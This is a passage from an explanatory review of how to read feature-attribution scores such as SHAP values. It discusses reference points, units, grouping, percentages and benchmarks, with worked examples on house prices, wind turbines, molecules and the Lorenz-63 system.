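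The 2017 paper tried this "supervised clustering" on 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study. A follow-up, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), applied it to census data on 2,000 people and found subgroups whose predicted incomes had similar explanations. Similarity depends on how the model uses the features, so two people can end up in the same group even if they differ greatly in features that the model ignores.

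Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, tested clustering by SHAP values on 1,500 artificial cases with ten features and three classes. Cases could reach the third class in two ways, with a positive first feature and a negative second one or the reverse. The raw data showed no clusters, but the SHAP values formed four, including two for the third class, one for each way of reaching it. They then used the method on 2,422 people in an Alzheimer's database, where they first had to rescale all 39 raw features to a zero-to-one range because the units differed.

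To avoid explaining noise, they calculate each person's SHAP values with a model trained on other people. Two people's scores can therefore come from different models with slightly different average outputs, which weakens the comparison between them. Repeating the procedure with new random splits and averaging the results should reduce the problem.

The clusters themselves seem to depend less on the model. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), Lin and Fukuyama repeated the artificial test with a decision tree, a model made of many trees and a neural network. The scores from all three formed the same four main groups, although the decision tree's scores also split into many small clusters that matched its end points. Lin and Fukuyama warn that UMAP, which they use to draw the clusters in two dimensions, can show clusters that don't exist.

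Some users also divide each column of scores by its overall size before looking for patterns, which is one of the options in the *Community Detection* paper. For clustering, this loses the main advantage of a common unit, because a feature that never moves the price by more than 50 dollars then counts as much as floor area.

The choice of reference matters less for clustering than for single scores, as long as all cases share it. For a naive Bayes classifier, Lemaire and Clérot prove that subtracting the reference shifts every case's scores by the same amounts, so the distances between cases stay the same. This also holds for the first house model, but not for models with interactions. If each case has its own reference, the distances can change even for additive models. The 20-year-old and 50-year-old houses from the beginning of this section would then have the same score for age, and clustering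 would treat them as equally old.

### A separate reference for each case

A separate reference for each data point often makes a single explanation more useful. In *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, Letzgus and Müller (2023) examine a model's overall behavior by comparing every data point with the lowest values in the training data, where the turbine produces almost nothing. Wind speed then accounts for most of the output, which doesn't help an engineer who wants to know why a turbine produced less than it should have in that wind. For single data points, they therefore use the average conditions at the same wind speed, with a rotor that faces straight into the wind.

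In two examples at the same wind speed, a turbine produced about 40 kilowatts more than expected in February and about 100 kilowatts less in September. The attributions show that the rotor was badly aligned in February, but that favourable air conditions more than made up for it. In September, they show poor conditions and no sign of a technical fault. The engineer can compare these amounts because the same wind speed gives both points the same reference. A loss of 100 kilowatts at another wind speed would be measured from a different reference. It might be a fifth of the expected output in a light wind and a twentieth in a strong one.

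*The Explanation Game* (2019) shows how much a common reference can hide. It explains one prediction of about 210 bicycle rentals, first against all the reference cases and then against five clusters of them.

| Reference cases | Share of all cases | Average prediction | Score for hour of day | Score for temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 151 | +3 | +47 |
| Cluster 1 | 12.9% | 309 | −86 | +14 |
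| Cluster 2 | 27.6% | 28 | +140 | +32 |
| Cluster 3 | 10.5% | 375 | −247 | +58 |
| Cluster 4 | 32.5% | 131 | +31 | +38 |
| Cluster 5 | 16.5% | 128 | −57 | +107 |

The hour adds 140 rentals compared with the quietest cluster and removes 247 compared with the busiest, but it seems irrelevant compared with all cases, where its score is +3. That score is roughly the average of the five below it, weighted by cluster size.

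A compromise is to use one fixed reference for each group of cases. Chen and colleagues did this for a model that predicts whether people will die within fifteen years. When a 74-year-old man is compared with the general population, his age and sex matter a lot. When he is compared with other older men, his sex no longer matters, his age matters less, and his physical activity matters much more. Chen and colleagues recommend grouping people by features they can't change, such as age and sex. Everyone in a group is then scored against the same reference, so their scores can be compared with each other, but not with the scores of people in another group, such as younger women.

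The totals can still be compared between groups if the explanation also includes each group's reference value. Suppose the average predicted price is 300,000 dollars in a city and 400,000 in one of its districts. A house at 420,000 dollars in that district is 20,000 above its reference value, and so is a house at 320,000 dollars in a district where the average is 300,000. The 100,000-dollar difference between the two houses comes from the difference between their districts' averages. The reference value can be given briefly, as in "+20,000 dollars compared with 400,000". Without it, a reader may well assume that all totals are measured from the same value.

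### Averages that cancel and averages that don't add up

Shapley values are additive, meaning that a player's values in two games add up to its value in the combined game (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020). So a feature's average score over many houses is its score in an explanation of their average price. But positive and negative scores can cancel, so many users average the absolute values instead. The table shows both averages for two houses.

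| | Area | Distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| House A | +10,000 | +4,000 | +14,000 |
| House B | −10,000 | +2,000 | −8,000 |
| Signed mean | 0 | +3,000 | +3,000 |
| Mean absolute score | 10,000 | 3,000 | 13,000 |

The signed means explain why the two houses cost 3,000 dollars more than the reference value on average. They also make area look irrelevant, although it has the largest effect on both prices. The mean absolute scores correct this and are still in dollars, but their sum of 13,000 dollars matches neither the average signed gap from the reference value, which is 3,000 dollars, nor the average absolute gap, which is 11,000 dollars.

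Signed means are of little use for a whole dataset if the reference value is the average prediction for the same data. They then always add up to zero, and in a linear model each one is zero. They are more informative for part of the data, such as one district or one of Lin and Fukuyama's clusters, where they explain how that part differs from the rest.

According to *φ-Table* (2025), users commonly average absolute SHAP values over a sample to rank a model's features. This average doesn't distinguish a rare large effect from a common small one. If 2% of houses have a swimming pool and a linear model adds 50,000 dollars for it, the pool feature's score is +49,000 dollars for those houses and −1,000 dollars for all others. The mean absolute score is 1,960 dollars. A feature that moves every predicted price up or down by 1,960 dollars has the same average, but for a house with a pool, it affects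 the prediction much less than the pool does.

### Percentages

Percentages let readers compare models with different units, such as a model of house prices and a model of electricity demand. But they hide the size of the effect, since half of a 1,000-dollar gap and half of a 100,000-dollar gap are both 50%.

Percentages of the gap also become unstable when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. If area adds 10,000 dollars and distance removes 9,900, the gap is 100 dollars, so area accounts for 10,000% of it and distance for −9,900%. If distance removes 10,100 dollars instead, the gap is −100 dollars, and the percentages become −10,000% and +10,100%. Here, changing one score by 200 dollars reverses both signs. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores is much more stable, giving about 50% for each feature in both cases, but the results are no longer shares of the gap.

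Percentages above 100% also occur in practice. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026), which explains the results of database queries, reports a group of records with a score of +63 dollars when the result is 44 dollars, or 143% of the result. Readers can easily check the dollar amount against the total, whereas "143% of the result" sounds like a mistake.

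Southam, Fan and Li (2026), in *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, had a similar problem with normalised scores. They wanted to see how the importance of features in a wind power forecast changes over the day and the year, and normalised the SHAP values to make the features comparable. They acknowledge that this may have hidden trends in individual features. For example, if all scores double in winter, their shares don't change.

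### From kilowatts to kilowatt-hours

Adding scores over time can change their unit. Power in kilowatts is a rate, and multiplying it by time gives energy. If a badly aligned rotor reduces a turbine's output by 40 kilowatts for ten minutes, the turbine loses 40 × 1/6, or about 6.7 kilowatt-hours. Adding up six such scores gives 240, but over that hour the turbine lost 40 kilowatts of power, or 40 kilowatt-hours of energy. With hourly data, the sum equals the energy in kilowatt-hours, so the mistake is easy to overlook.

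Scores with different references can be added, even though they can't be compared directly. Suppose each ten-minute score describes a loss relative to the output expected at that wind speed. Because the scores are additive, their sum explains the difference between the energy the turbine produced and what it should have produced. The expected output changes from one interval to the next, but its total is still meaningful.

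The sum covers only the intervals in the data. Letzgus and Müller removed periods when the turbines were idle, when operators had limited their output, or when data were missing, and kept about half of the original measurements. This filtering makes sense for training a model, but the total loss over the remaining data would not be the loss for the whole period.

Southam and colleagues' model predicts the next 24 hours at once, and for some of their charts they add a feature's scores over all 24 hourly forecasts. If the forecasts are in kilowatts, the sum is the feature's contribution to the day's energy in kilowatt-hours. The sum doesn't show when the feature matters. In their separate hourly results, the latest power reading is important for only about the first seven hours, after which the turbine's location matters more. If a feature added 40 kilowatts for twelve hours and removed 40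 for the next twelve, its scores would sum to zero.

In other units, adding contributions over time doesn't give a useful total. If a feature raises a temperature forecast by 2 degrees on each of three days, the sum of 6 degrees isn't a contribution to any temperature, so an average is the better summary.

### Adding features into groups

When a model has hundreds of features, users often want one score for each group of related features, such as those describing a house's location. The simplest way to get one is to add the scores of the features in the group. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) does this for graph neural networks, adding the scores of each node's features. The node scores still add up to the prediction minus the reference value, because each feature belongs to exactly one node. The feature scores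 must keep their signs when added, or features that raise the prediction and features that lower it would count the same way.

If groups overlap, adding up their scores counts some features twice. Chen and colleagues had this problem with genes, which can belong to several biological pathways. They add up the scores within each pathway and then scale these sums to remove the excess. Genes that belong to no pathway go into a remainder.

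*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) instead treats each group of features as a single player in the Shapley formula. A group's score can then differ from the sum of its members' scores. Suppose a model adds 30,000 dollars only if a house has a sea view, has a balcony and faces south. When a house with all three features is compared with a house that has none, each feature gets 10,000 dollars, so the balcony and the direction together get 20,000. If those two form one group, the only players are the group and the view. Both are necessary for the increase, so each gets 15,000 dollars.

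Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if features in different groups don't interact in the model and are statistically independent. In simulations with ten features, the difference grew as the correlation between groups increased. They also report a large difference for some nonlinear interactions between pairs of independent features. This seems to conflict with the Shapley formula, which splits an interaction between two independent features equally whether or not each belongs to a larger group. Their random sampling may explain some of that difference. The methods do give different results when three or more features interact, as in the sea view example.

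Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, since it takes longer to compute and isn't a proper Shapley value for the groups. With 50 features in 5 groups, their method reduces the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10 trillion. It also works well when one feature takes up several columns, such as fuel type coded as a yes-or-no column for each fuel. But the sum is the better choice if a reader will also see the individual features' scores, because a location score of 15,000 dollars above two location features of 10,000 each looks like an error.

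The Shapley axioms don't determine whether the players should be single features or groups of features. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) shows that the group Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies the axioms for a given set of groups, just as the ordinary Shapley value is for single features.

The difference can be very large for a large group. The *Closed-Form* paper treats each record in a database as a player and adds up the scores of the records in a group. Suppose half of a shop's orders come from members and average 60 dollars, while the other half come from other customers and average 40. The average across all orders is 50 dollars.

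| Method | Members | Other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of single orders, 10 orders | +40.7 | +9.3 | 50 |
| Sum of single orders, 1,000 orders | +62.5 | −12.5 | 50 |
| Each group as one player | +35 | +15 | 50 |

The averages and proportions are the same in each row, yet the members' score rises by more than half when the shop has more orders. This is because the paper's formula adds the members' share of the average, which is 30 dollars, to their deviation from the average times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of orders. The paper therefore warns against directly comparing scores from periods with very different numbers of records, and recommends reporting the two parts separately. Treating each group as one player would remove the problem in this example, because there would be two players however many orders there were.

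### Outputs in different units

A weather model may predict temperature and air pressure at once. Suppose humidity contributes 2 °C and 100 pascals to a forecast, and wind contributes 1 °C and 300 pascals. Adding the numbers without their units gives 102 for humidity and 301 for wind, so wind ranks first. With pressure in kilopascals, the sums are 2.1 and 1.3, so humidity ranks first. The ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

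Standardising the outputs removes the dependence on units. If temperature has a standard deviation of 4 °C and pressure one of 500 pascals, humidity scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and wind scores 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85. These scores are in standard deviations, so they would change with data from a region with steadier weather. Higgs and colleagues standardise their data before adding up absolute scores over the three outputs of the Lorenz-63 system.

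If the outputs have a common use, a user can convert their scores to a common unit. For example, an energy company that knows the cost of a degree and of a pascal can express both contributions in dollars and add them with their signs. Otherwise it is safer to keep the outputs separate. Lemaire and Clérot advise this even for classifiers, where the scores for all classes are in log-odds, because adding up their absolute values hides which class a feature supports. Clustering doesn't require a single score per feature, since each combination of feature and class can have its own column.

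## Are the amounts right? Tests against known quantities

Scores can be in dollars, add up to the right total and still give each feature the wrong amount. In the first house model, the correct contributions are +60,000 dollars for area, +10,000 for age and −12,000 for distance. Scores of +35,000, +24,000 and −1,000 also add up to 58,000 dollars and rank the features in the same order. Checking the total would not reveal the error, nor would most tests researchers use to compare attribution methods.

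### Tests that look only at the order

According to Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), who present *BEExAI*, a software package for evaluating explanations, most tests of faithfulness mask the features in the order of their scores and record how the prediction changes. If the scores are good, masking the top features should change the prediction a lot. The sizes of the scores matter only because they set the order, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 would do as well as the correct amounts if they ranked the features the same way. Recent work still relies on such tests. Murphy and Shrestha, for example, rank the features by the size of their scores and use the top 20% when they compare methods on bicycle rentals, house prices and wine ratings.

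Some benchmarks start from known amounts and then discard most of the information. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses artificial data in which a known formula determines each case's class. In its linear dataset, a feature's true contribution is its weight times its distance from the average, as in the house-price table. The benchmark then drops the signs and divides each contribution by the total. For the house, the benchmark's correct answer would be 73% for area, 12% for age and 15% for distance. An explanation in which distance raised the price by 12,000 dollars instead of lowering it would have the same percentages.

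Comparing methods with each other doesn't show whether the amounts are right either. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. Two methods that agree may do so only because they share a reference point.

Hama, Mase and Owen proposed a measure for regression that partly reflects amounts, the area between the curves. It measures how far the output departs from a straight line as features are reset to their reference values in the order of their scores. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon used it to test XpertAI. In the first house model, resetting area, then age, then distance changes the predicted price from 358,000 dollars to 298,000, 288,000 and finally 300,000. If each reset counts as one step, the area between this path and the straight line is 72,000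 dollars. With age and distance in the wrong order, it is only 50,000. The drop of 22,000 equals the difference between the two features' contributions, so a mistake in the order reduces the area more when the contributions differ more.

However, the test still uses the scores only to sort the features, so the wrong scores of +35,000, +24,000 and −1,000 dollars would get the full 72,000. Correct amounts don't always get the best result, either. Suppose a sea view and a balcony add 10,000 dollars only in combination, and a garage adds 6,000. The Shapley values are 5,000, 5,000 and 6,000 dollars, so the test removes the garage first. Removing the view first would lower the price faster, because the whole 10,000 dollars would disappear at once.

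### Measures that use the amounts

The direct test of amounts is to compare each score with the correct one. Letzgus and colleagues chose the mean squared error for their 2022 benchmark because it reflects the size of the scores as well as their order. For the wrong house-price scores, the errors are −25,000, +14,000 and +11,000 dollars. Their root mean square is about 17,700 dollars, so the typical error is larger than the true contribution of age or distance.

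Testing whether the amounts are right requires a correct answer, which is hard to find. In the 2022 benchmark, the "correct" scores were Shapley values, so a low error meant that LRP's scores were close to those of another attribution method. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the answer into the model, using small neural networks written by hand, each paired with artificial data. A network trained on the same data might predict equally well but use the features differently, and then nobody could tell whether the method or the network caused a poor score.

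Each hand-written network tests one kind of behaviour. One computes a weighted sum. Another has features that cancel the effect of others, much as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. A third depends on a feature whose value is zero. Gradient times input always gives such a feature a score of zero, even when the value is extremely informative, as a heart rate of zero would be. The default measure for six of the package's artificial datasets is mean squared error. While testing common methods, Lee, Wong and colleagues found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of them.

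The correct attributions are rarely disputed for a weighted sum with an agreed reference point, but when features interact, someone has to choose which answer counts as correct. In the model that multiplies floor area by a local rate, 60,000, 70,000 and 80,000 dollars are all defensible scores for area. A benchmark that accepts only one of them partly measures whether a method shares its convention.

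The infidelity measure, which both packages include, doesn't require a known correct answer. One version resets groups of features and compares the fall in the output with the sum of the group's scores. This tests amounts, but even exact Shapley values can fail it, because no list of one score per feature can pass every such test when features interact. In the area-times-rate model, resetting the area alone lowers the price by 80,000 dollars, while its Shapley value is 70,000. Resetting the rate alone lowers the price by 120,000, while its Shapley value is 110,000. The Shapley values match the fall only when both features are reset, which lowers the price by 180,000. Scores of 80,000 and 120,000 would pass the first two tests but miss the third by 20,000.

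### A turbine that faces slightly off the wind

Letzgus and Müller found a way to test amounts on largely real data. They took two years of ten-minute measurements from wind turbines with a maximum output of 2,000 kilowatts and added a fault of known size. The fault is yaw misalignment, which means that the rotor doesn't face straight into the wind. They added random misalignments of up to 15 degrees and lowered the recorded output to match. For an output *P* and an angle δ, the loss is

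$$\text{loss}=P\,(1-\cos^3\delta)$$

The power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed, and the formula uses only the part of the wind's speed directed straight at the rotor. When δ is 15 degrees, cos³δ is 0.901, so a turbine that would otherwise produce 1,000 kilowatts loses about 99. The paper's appendix, presumably by mistake, gives the loss as *P* cos³δ, which is the power that remains. Letzgus and Müller left the output unchanged in winds strong enough for the turbine to reach its maximum output.

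They then trained a small neural network, with two layers of three neurons, to predict the output from wind speed, air density, turbulence and misalignment. For each case, they compared the Shapley value of misalignment with the true loss, using three reference points. The first set every feature to its lowest value, which is zero after rescaling. The second used the average of every feature, the usual choice in wind energy research. The third, which they call informed, assumed a perfectly aligned rotor and used the average air density and turbulence at the measured wind speed.

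A simplified example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the output depends only on wind and misalignment. An aligned rotor would produce 1,000 kilowatts in the present wind and 400 in an average wind. The average misalignment is 7.5 degrees. The rotor is 15 degrees off, so the true loss in the present wind is 99 kilowatts.

| Reference point | Effect if misalignment switches first | Effect if wind switches first | Shapley value |
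|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 kW | −99 kW | −49 kW |
| Mean | −29 kW | −73 kW | −51 kW |
| Informed | −99 kW | −99 kW | −99 kW |

With the zero reference, the first order adds the misalignment when there is no wind, so there is no power to lose. The mean reference compares the rotor with one that is already 7.5 degrees off, partly in a weaker wind. Both sets of Shapley values are correct for their own comparison, but an engineer wants to know how much power this rotor would have produced in this wind if it had faced straight into it.

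Letzgus and Müller's results fit this pattern. The scores from the zero and mean references did not match the true losses, while those from the informed reference came much closer. Letzgus had reported the same ranking of the three references for two of the turbines in *XAI for Transparent Wind Turbine Power Curve Models* (2022). For technical features in general, he recommends using the value in a healthy turbine as the reference.

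This is better evidence than a comparison between methods, because the true loss doesn't come from an attribution method. But it covers only one of the four features, and nobody knew the correct amounts for air density and turbulence. The artificial loss also follows a smooth formula, which a network can probably learn more easily than the effects of a real fault.

The February and September explanations in the previous section use the informed reference. The attributions point to a misaligned rotor in February, when output was about 40 kilowatts above expectation, rather than in September, when it was about 100 kilowatts below. An operator who looked only at output could have suspected September and sent a technician at the wrong time.

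According to Letzgus, the network's error was about 10 kilowatts in both cases, which is a tenth of a 100-kilowatt deviation but a quarter of a 40-kilowatt one. Networks of this type had a typical error of about 34 kilowatts over the test year, so in an ordinary ten-minute interval, a deviation of 40 kilowatts may be mostly error. Letzgus and Müller recommend trusting an explanation more when the prediction is close to the measured output. They add that attributions can reveal a cause only if the model has captured its effect.

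Letzgus, Müller and Montavon repeated the test with LRP on one turbine, again with artificial losses. Standard LRP systematically overstated the loss from misalignment. They attributed this to LRP mixing in effects from other parts of the turbine's operating range, such as light winds. With XpertAI and five bands matched to the turbine's operating regions, the scores were much closer to the true losses on average. They compared XpertAI only with standard LRP, so the test doesn't show whether it beats Shapley values with an informed reference. With four features and a single reference point, Shapley values need only 16 runs of the model, so they are the simpler choice here.

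### Agreement with physics, apart from the amounts

Letzgus and Müller also compared whole sets of attributions with those of a simple physical model, which corrects the manufacturer's power curve for air density and turbulence. They wanted to know which models would keep working in conditions absent from the training data. Among models trained on at most three months of data, the error on held-back data from the same months correlated only weakly (0.26) with the error over a full test year. Similarity to the physical model's attributions predicted the full-year error better. The correlation was −0.63, so models whose attributions were closer to the physical model's tended to make smaller errors.

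This is a good reason to look at attributions when choosing a model, but it doesn't show that the amounts are right. Letzgus and Müller measured similarity by correlation, which would stay the same if all of a model's scores doubled. They chose correlation because the physical model is only a rough approximation and they didn't want to penalise models for improving on it. Even the learned models whose attributions closely followed the physical pattern gave larger amounts to air density and turbulence than the physical model did. More advanced simulations also suggest larger amounts, so the learned amounts may well be better.

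### Energy in molecules

In their experiment with molecules, Letzgus and colleagues used LRP to divide a prediction among a molecule's atoms and bonds. The prediction was the energy needed to break up the molecule, and they had no known amounts to compare the shares with. They explained two versions of the network, SchNet. The first had a reference value of zero and an average error of 0.017 electronvolts. They retrained the second with a reference value equal to the average energy per atom in molecules that have only single bonds, and its average error was 0.015 electronvolts.

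In the first version, the atoms received most of the energy, and the differences between the bonds were hard to see. In the second, the atoms received less, so the bonds stood out. In a picture of paracetamol, the double bond and the ring have high scores and the single bonds have low ones, which is easier for a chemist to read. However, on average over the 100 test molecules, both versions ranked the types of bond as chemists would expect, so the ranking can't show which version's amounts are closer to the truth. Readers also can't compare the averages with published bond energies, because the chart uses arbitrary units.

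Letzgus and colleagues then stretched one carbon-oxygen bond by 0.4 ångströms (0.04 nanometres). This should make the molecule less stable, and both networks predicted that less energy would be needed to break the molecule apart. In the retrained network's explanation, the scores near the stretched bond fell sharply and some became negative, while the first network's explanation hardly changed.

But the two networks predicted different changes, 1.45 electronvolts for the first and 2.46 for the second, a gap about 60 times the average error of either network on ordinary molecules. The retrained network is therefore a different model, at least for stretched molecules, and its clearer explanation doesn't show how the first network made its prediction. Letzgus and colleagues note only that both changes are in the expected direction. A quantum-mechanical calculation of the stretched molecule's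 energy could show which prediction is more accurate, but not how to divide the change among the bonds. Restructuring avoids this problem in networks that allow it.

### A chaotic system with known equations

Higgs and colleagues chose the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of the atmosphere whose trajectories form two wings. Its equations are fully known, so they could calculate reference explanations without using a network. They trained a network to predict the system's state 25 small time steps ahead. On test data, the network's R², the share of the variation it accounts for, was 0.9999.

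Higgs and colleagues used the equations to calculate how much each variable's future value depends on each variable's present value. These are the true sensitivities, and weather forecasters have long used the same calculation on conventional models. They then replaced the network's gradients with the true sensitivities in the formulas of existing methods, which gave them one reference for each of three families of methods.

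| Family | Question | Reference from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How would the forecast respond to a small change in this variable? | True sensitivity |
| Gradient times input, LRP | How much does this variable contribute, relative to a zero point built into the method? | True sensitivity × value of the variable |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley value | How much does it contribute, relative to a state that the user chose? | Average true sensitivity on the way from that state × difference in the variable |

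They compared seven methods with these references at 500 points. Most methods agreed well with their own family's reference and much less with the others.

| Measure | Reference for the same family | Reference for another family |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with the correct sign | 90–100% | 65–76% |
| Correlation between sizes of scores | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The families look fairly similar when judged by the signs of their scores alone, but they differ much more clearly in the sizes. A forecaster who used gradients to answer a question about contributions would get many of the signs right, but most of the amounts would be useless.

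The second row leaves out the LRP rule that Letzgus and colleagues used for faces, which passes on only positive contributions. That rule agreed less well with its family's reference, which is another reason not to read those heatmaps as numbers of years. Shapley values also match the third reference less closely than Integrated Gradients does, because that reference uses the Integrated Gradients formula.

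Surprisingly, for six of the seven methods, the scores departed most from their own reference in the stable parts of the wings, where the network forecasts best. They agreed better in the unstable region between the wings, where small differences in the starting state grow quickly and forecasts are harder. Higgs and colleagues attribute this to errors not growing much in the stable parts, so a network can predict the next state well even if it has the wrong sensitivities. In the unstable region, it has to learn the sensitivities to forecast at all. Forecast error rose with instability, though only weakly (rank correlation 0.23), while the errors in the attributions tended to fall. An R² of 0.9999 therefore doesn't guarantee that the attributions match the physics. Where they don't, the method may still describe the network correctly.

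Even this study tests only relative amounts. Correlations don't change if every score doubles, and the measure of error at single points doesn't either, because it uses the angle between two sets of scores. A method whose amounts were all twice the correct size could still get perfect results on both. Higgs and colleagues had the true sensitivities, so they could also have reported the error in the absolute amounts.

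Full-scale weather models show why that would be useful. Higgs and colleagues describe two comparisons between neural networks and conventional models, whose sensitivities forecasters can calculate from physical equations. For the storm Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that both kinds of model linked the storm's strengthening to the same narrow band of moisture, so the models agreed about the pattern. Tian and colleagues (2026) examined GraphCast, a neural network for global weather forecasts, and found that its sensitivities to moisture were about ten times as large as those of a conventional model. They calculated GraphCast's gradients exactly, so the difference came from the models, not the method. The conventional model is also an approximation, but that makes it hard to explain a factor of ten, and comparing the sensitivities by correlation might not have revealed the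 difference at all.

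## Does an attribution of 5,000 dollars mean that the feature is worth 5,000 dollars?

Suppose an explanation of a predicted house price lists +5,000 dollars for the garage. A reader could interpret that number in at least four ways, and only the first always follows from the attribution.

| Possible meaning of "+5,000 dollars for the garage" | Does it follow? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
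| The garage's share of the gap between this prediction and the reference value | Yes, if the method is complete | The attribution itself |
| The change in the prediction if the same house had no garage | Only in special cases | Running the model again without the garage |
| The change in the sale price if an owner built a garage | No | Evidence from owners who built garages |
| A fair price for the garage | No | Building costs and what buyers will pay |

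In a linear model, the attribution to a garage equals the change in the prediction from removing it, if the reference house has no garage. This no longer holds when features interact. In the earlier example of a model that adds 10,000 dollars only to houses with both a sea view and a balcony, each of the two features gets a Shapley value of 5,000 dollars. Removing the balcony from such a house lowers its predicted price by 10,000 dollars, while adding a balcony to a house without a sea view changes nothing. The Shapley value is the average of these two amounts, and the balcony does not change the prediction by 5,000 dollars for any house.

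Even the sign of an attribution can mislead. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a model with one feature, 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For someone with *x* = 1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature's score is +2. The output is already at its maximum, so a higher *x* would lower it, but that person may well take the positive score to mean the opposite. The same paper shows that if a model multiplies independent features that all average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. With two features of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, but adding 1 to the first raises the output by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10.

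Changing a real house is different from changing an input. An owner who builds a garage may also lose part of the garden, whereas a user of the model can change one input and leave the rest alone. If estate agents take more photographs of expensive houses, a model could also attribute 5,000 dollars to the number of photographs, although taking more of them would not raise the price by that amount. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true feature of an object from the value that someone enters into the model. The entered value does cause the output, but studying that effect neither requires nor provides knowledge of causes outside the computer. They point out that the predicted quantity may even cause the features, as the price of a house affects the number of photographs in this example. Sarpong and Commey consider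 confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts such questions by what makes a feature irrelevant. A feature can be irrelevant because the model's output never depends on it, because it carries no information about the outcome, or because changing it in the world would not change the outcome. The number of photographs would be relevant in the first two senses but not the third.

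Whether 5,000 dollars is a fair price for a part depends on things outside the model, such as what the buyer already owns. In the model with the sea view, a balcony adds 10,000 dollars for one owner and nothing for another. Not all the rules behind Shapley values are about fairness, despite their reputation for it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* quotes two game theorists who call the additivity rule "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. In the auction that sold an item for 1,100 dollars, the second bidder gets 450 dollars of the credit but pays nothing. Cornell's telephone bills were both attributions and prices only because the university had adopted the formula as its tariff.

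### Area, rooms and 60,000 dollars

When features are correlated, even a feature's share of the prediction depends on a convention. Suppose a model predicts a house's price as 3,000 dollars per square metre and doesn't use the number of rooms. In the data, every house has exactly one room per 20 square metres. The house whose prediction we want to explain has 120 square metres and 6 rooms, and the average house has 100 square metres and 5 rooms. Their predicted prices differ by 60,000 dollars.

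To calculate Shapley values, someone has to define the output *v(S)* when only the features in *S* are present. There are two common definitions:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad\text{or}\qquad v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Both definitions give an average output. Under the left one, the software draws the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones, which is called independent replacement, or the marginal or interventional convention. Under the right one, it draws them based on the present ones, which is called the conditional or observational convention.

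| Convention | Price change when only the area is known | Price change when only the room count is known | Share for area | Share for rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | +60,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Inference from present features | +60,000 | +60,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Under inference, knowing that a house has 6 rooms is as informative as knowing that it has 120 square metres. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole 60,000 dollars, and each comes first in half the orders.

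Janzing and colleagues use a similar example, with two features that are always equal, to argue for independent replacement. They want to know what happens to the output when someone sets some inputs and leaves the others as they usually are, which breaks the link between area and rooms. A feature that the model does not use then always gets zero. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this matters for fairness, because an auditor may require that a feature play no role in a model, and inference can give the feature a nonzero score even when the model does not use it.

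Inference can also make a discriminatory model look less discriminatory than it is. *The Explanation Game* describes a model that recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are men. In its data, all good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the recommendation score is 0.1 above average. Inference attributes 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, as if the model had used his lifting ability. Independent replacement attributes the whole 0.1 to his sex.

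One argument for inference is that independent replacement creates artificial inputs, such as a house with 120 square metres and one room. The paper on the software package *shapr* (2025) argues that a model's output for combinations absent from its training data has little practical relevance. Such inputs are harmless in the example, where the room count has no effect, but a model that uses both features could return almost anything for such a house. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* cites an attack that exploits this, using models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on artificial ones, so that KernelSHAP's explanations look fair. Inference can also reveal that a permitted feature, such as postcode, stands in for a forbidden one, such as ethnicity. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) therefore considers inference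 the right convention for asking which features carry information about the prediction.

Inference has its own drawbacks. It requires estimating how the absent features depend on every possible group of present ones, and the scores change when the list of features changes. In the model that multiplies area by a local rate, suppose area and rate are independent and the reference house is average in both. Area then gets 70,000 dollars of the 180,000-dollar gap and the rate gets 110,000. If the explanation also lists a room count that moves exactly with the area, area and rooms get about 33,300 dollars each and the rate gets about 113,300, which is 3,300 more than before, although the model is the same.

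Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. They favour independent replacement for explaining a refused loan, because the applicant has to deal with the bank's own model. Using data from a lending website, they reset each applicant's features to the average in order of the features' scores. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the scores came from independent replacement. This had to happen, because in a model that is linear in log-odds, a feature's score under independent replacement is exactly the change from resetting that feature.

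For biological research, they favour inference. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that used only some of the genes. Ranking genes by their average scores under inference recovered more of the 40, because a gene left out of the model could still get credit if it was correlated with genes the model used. Researchers can use such a ranking to choose genes for further tests, but it isn't evidence that the amounts are right.

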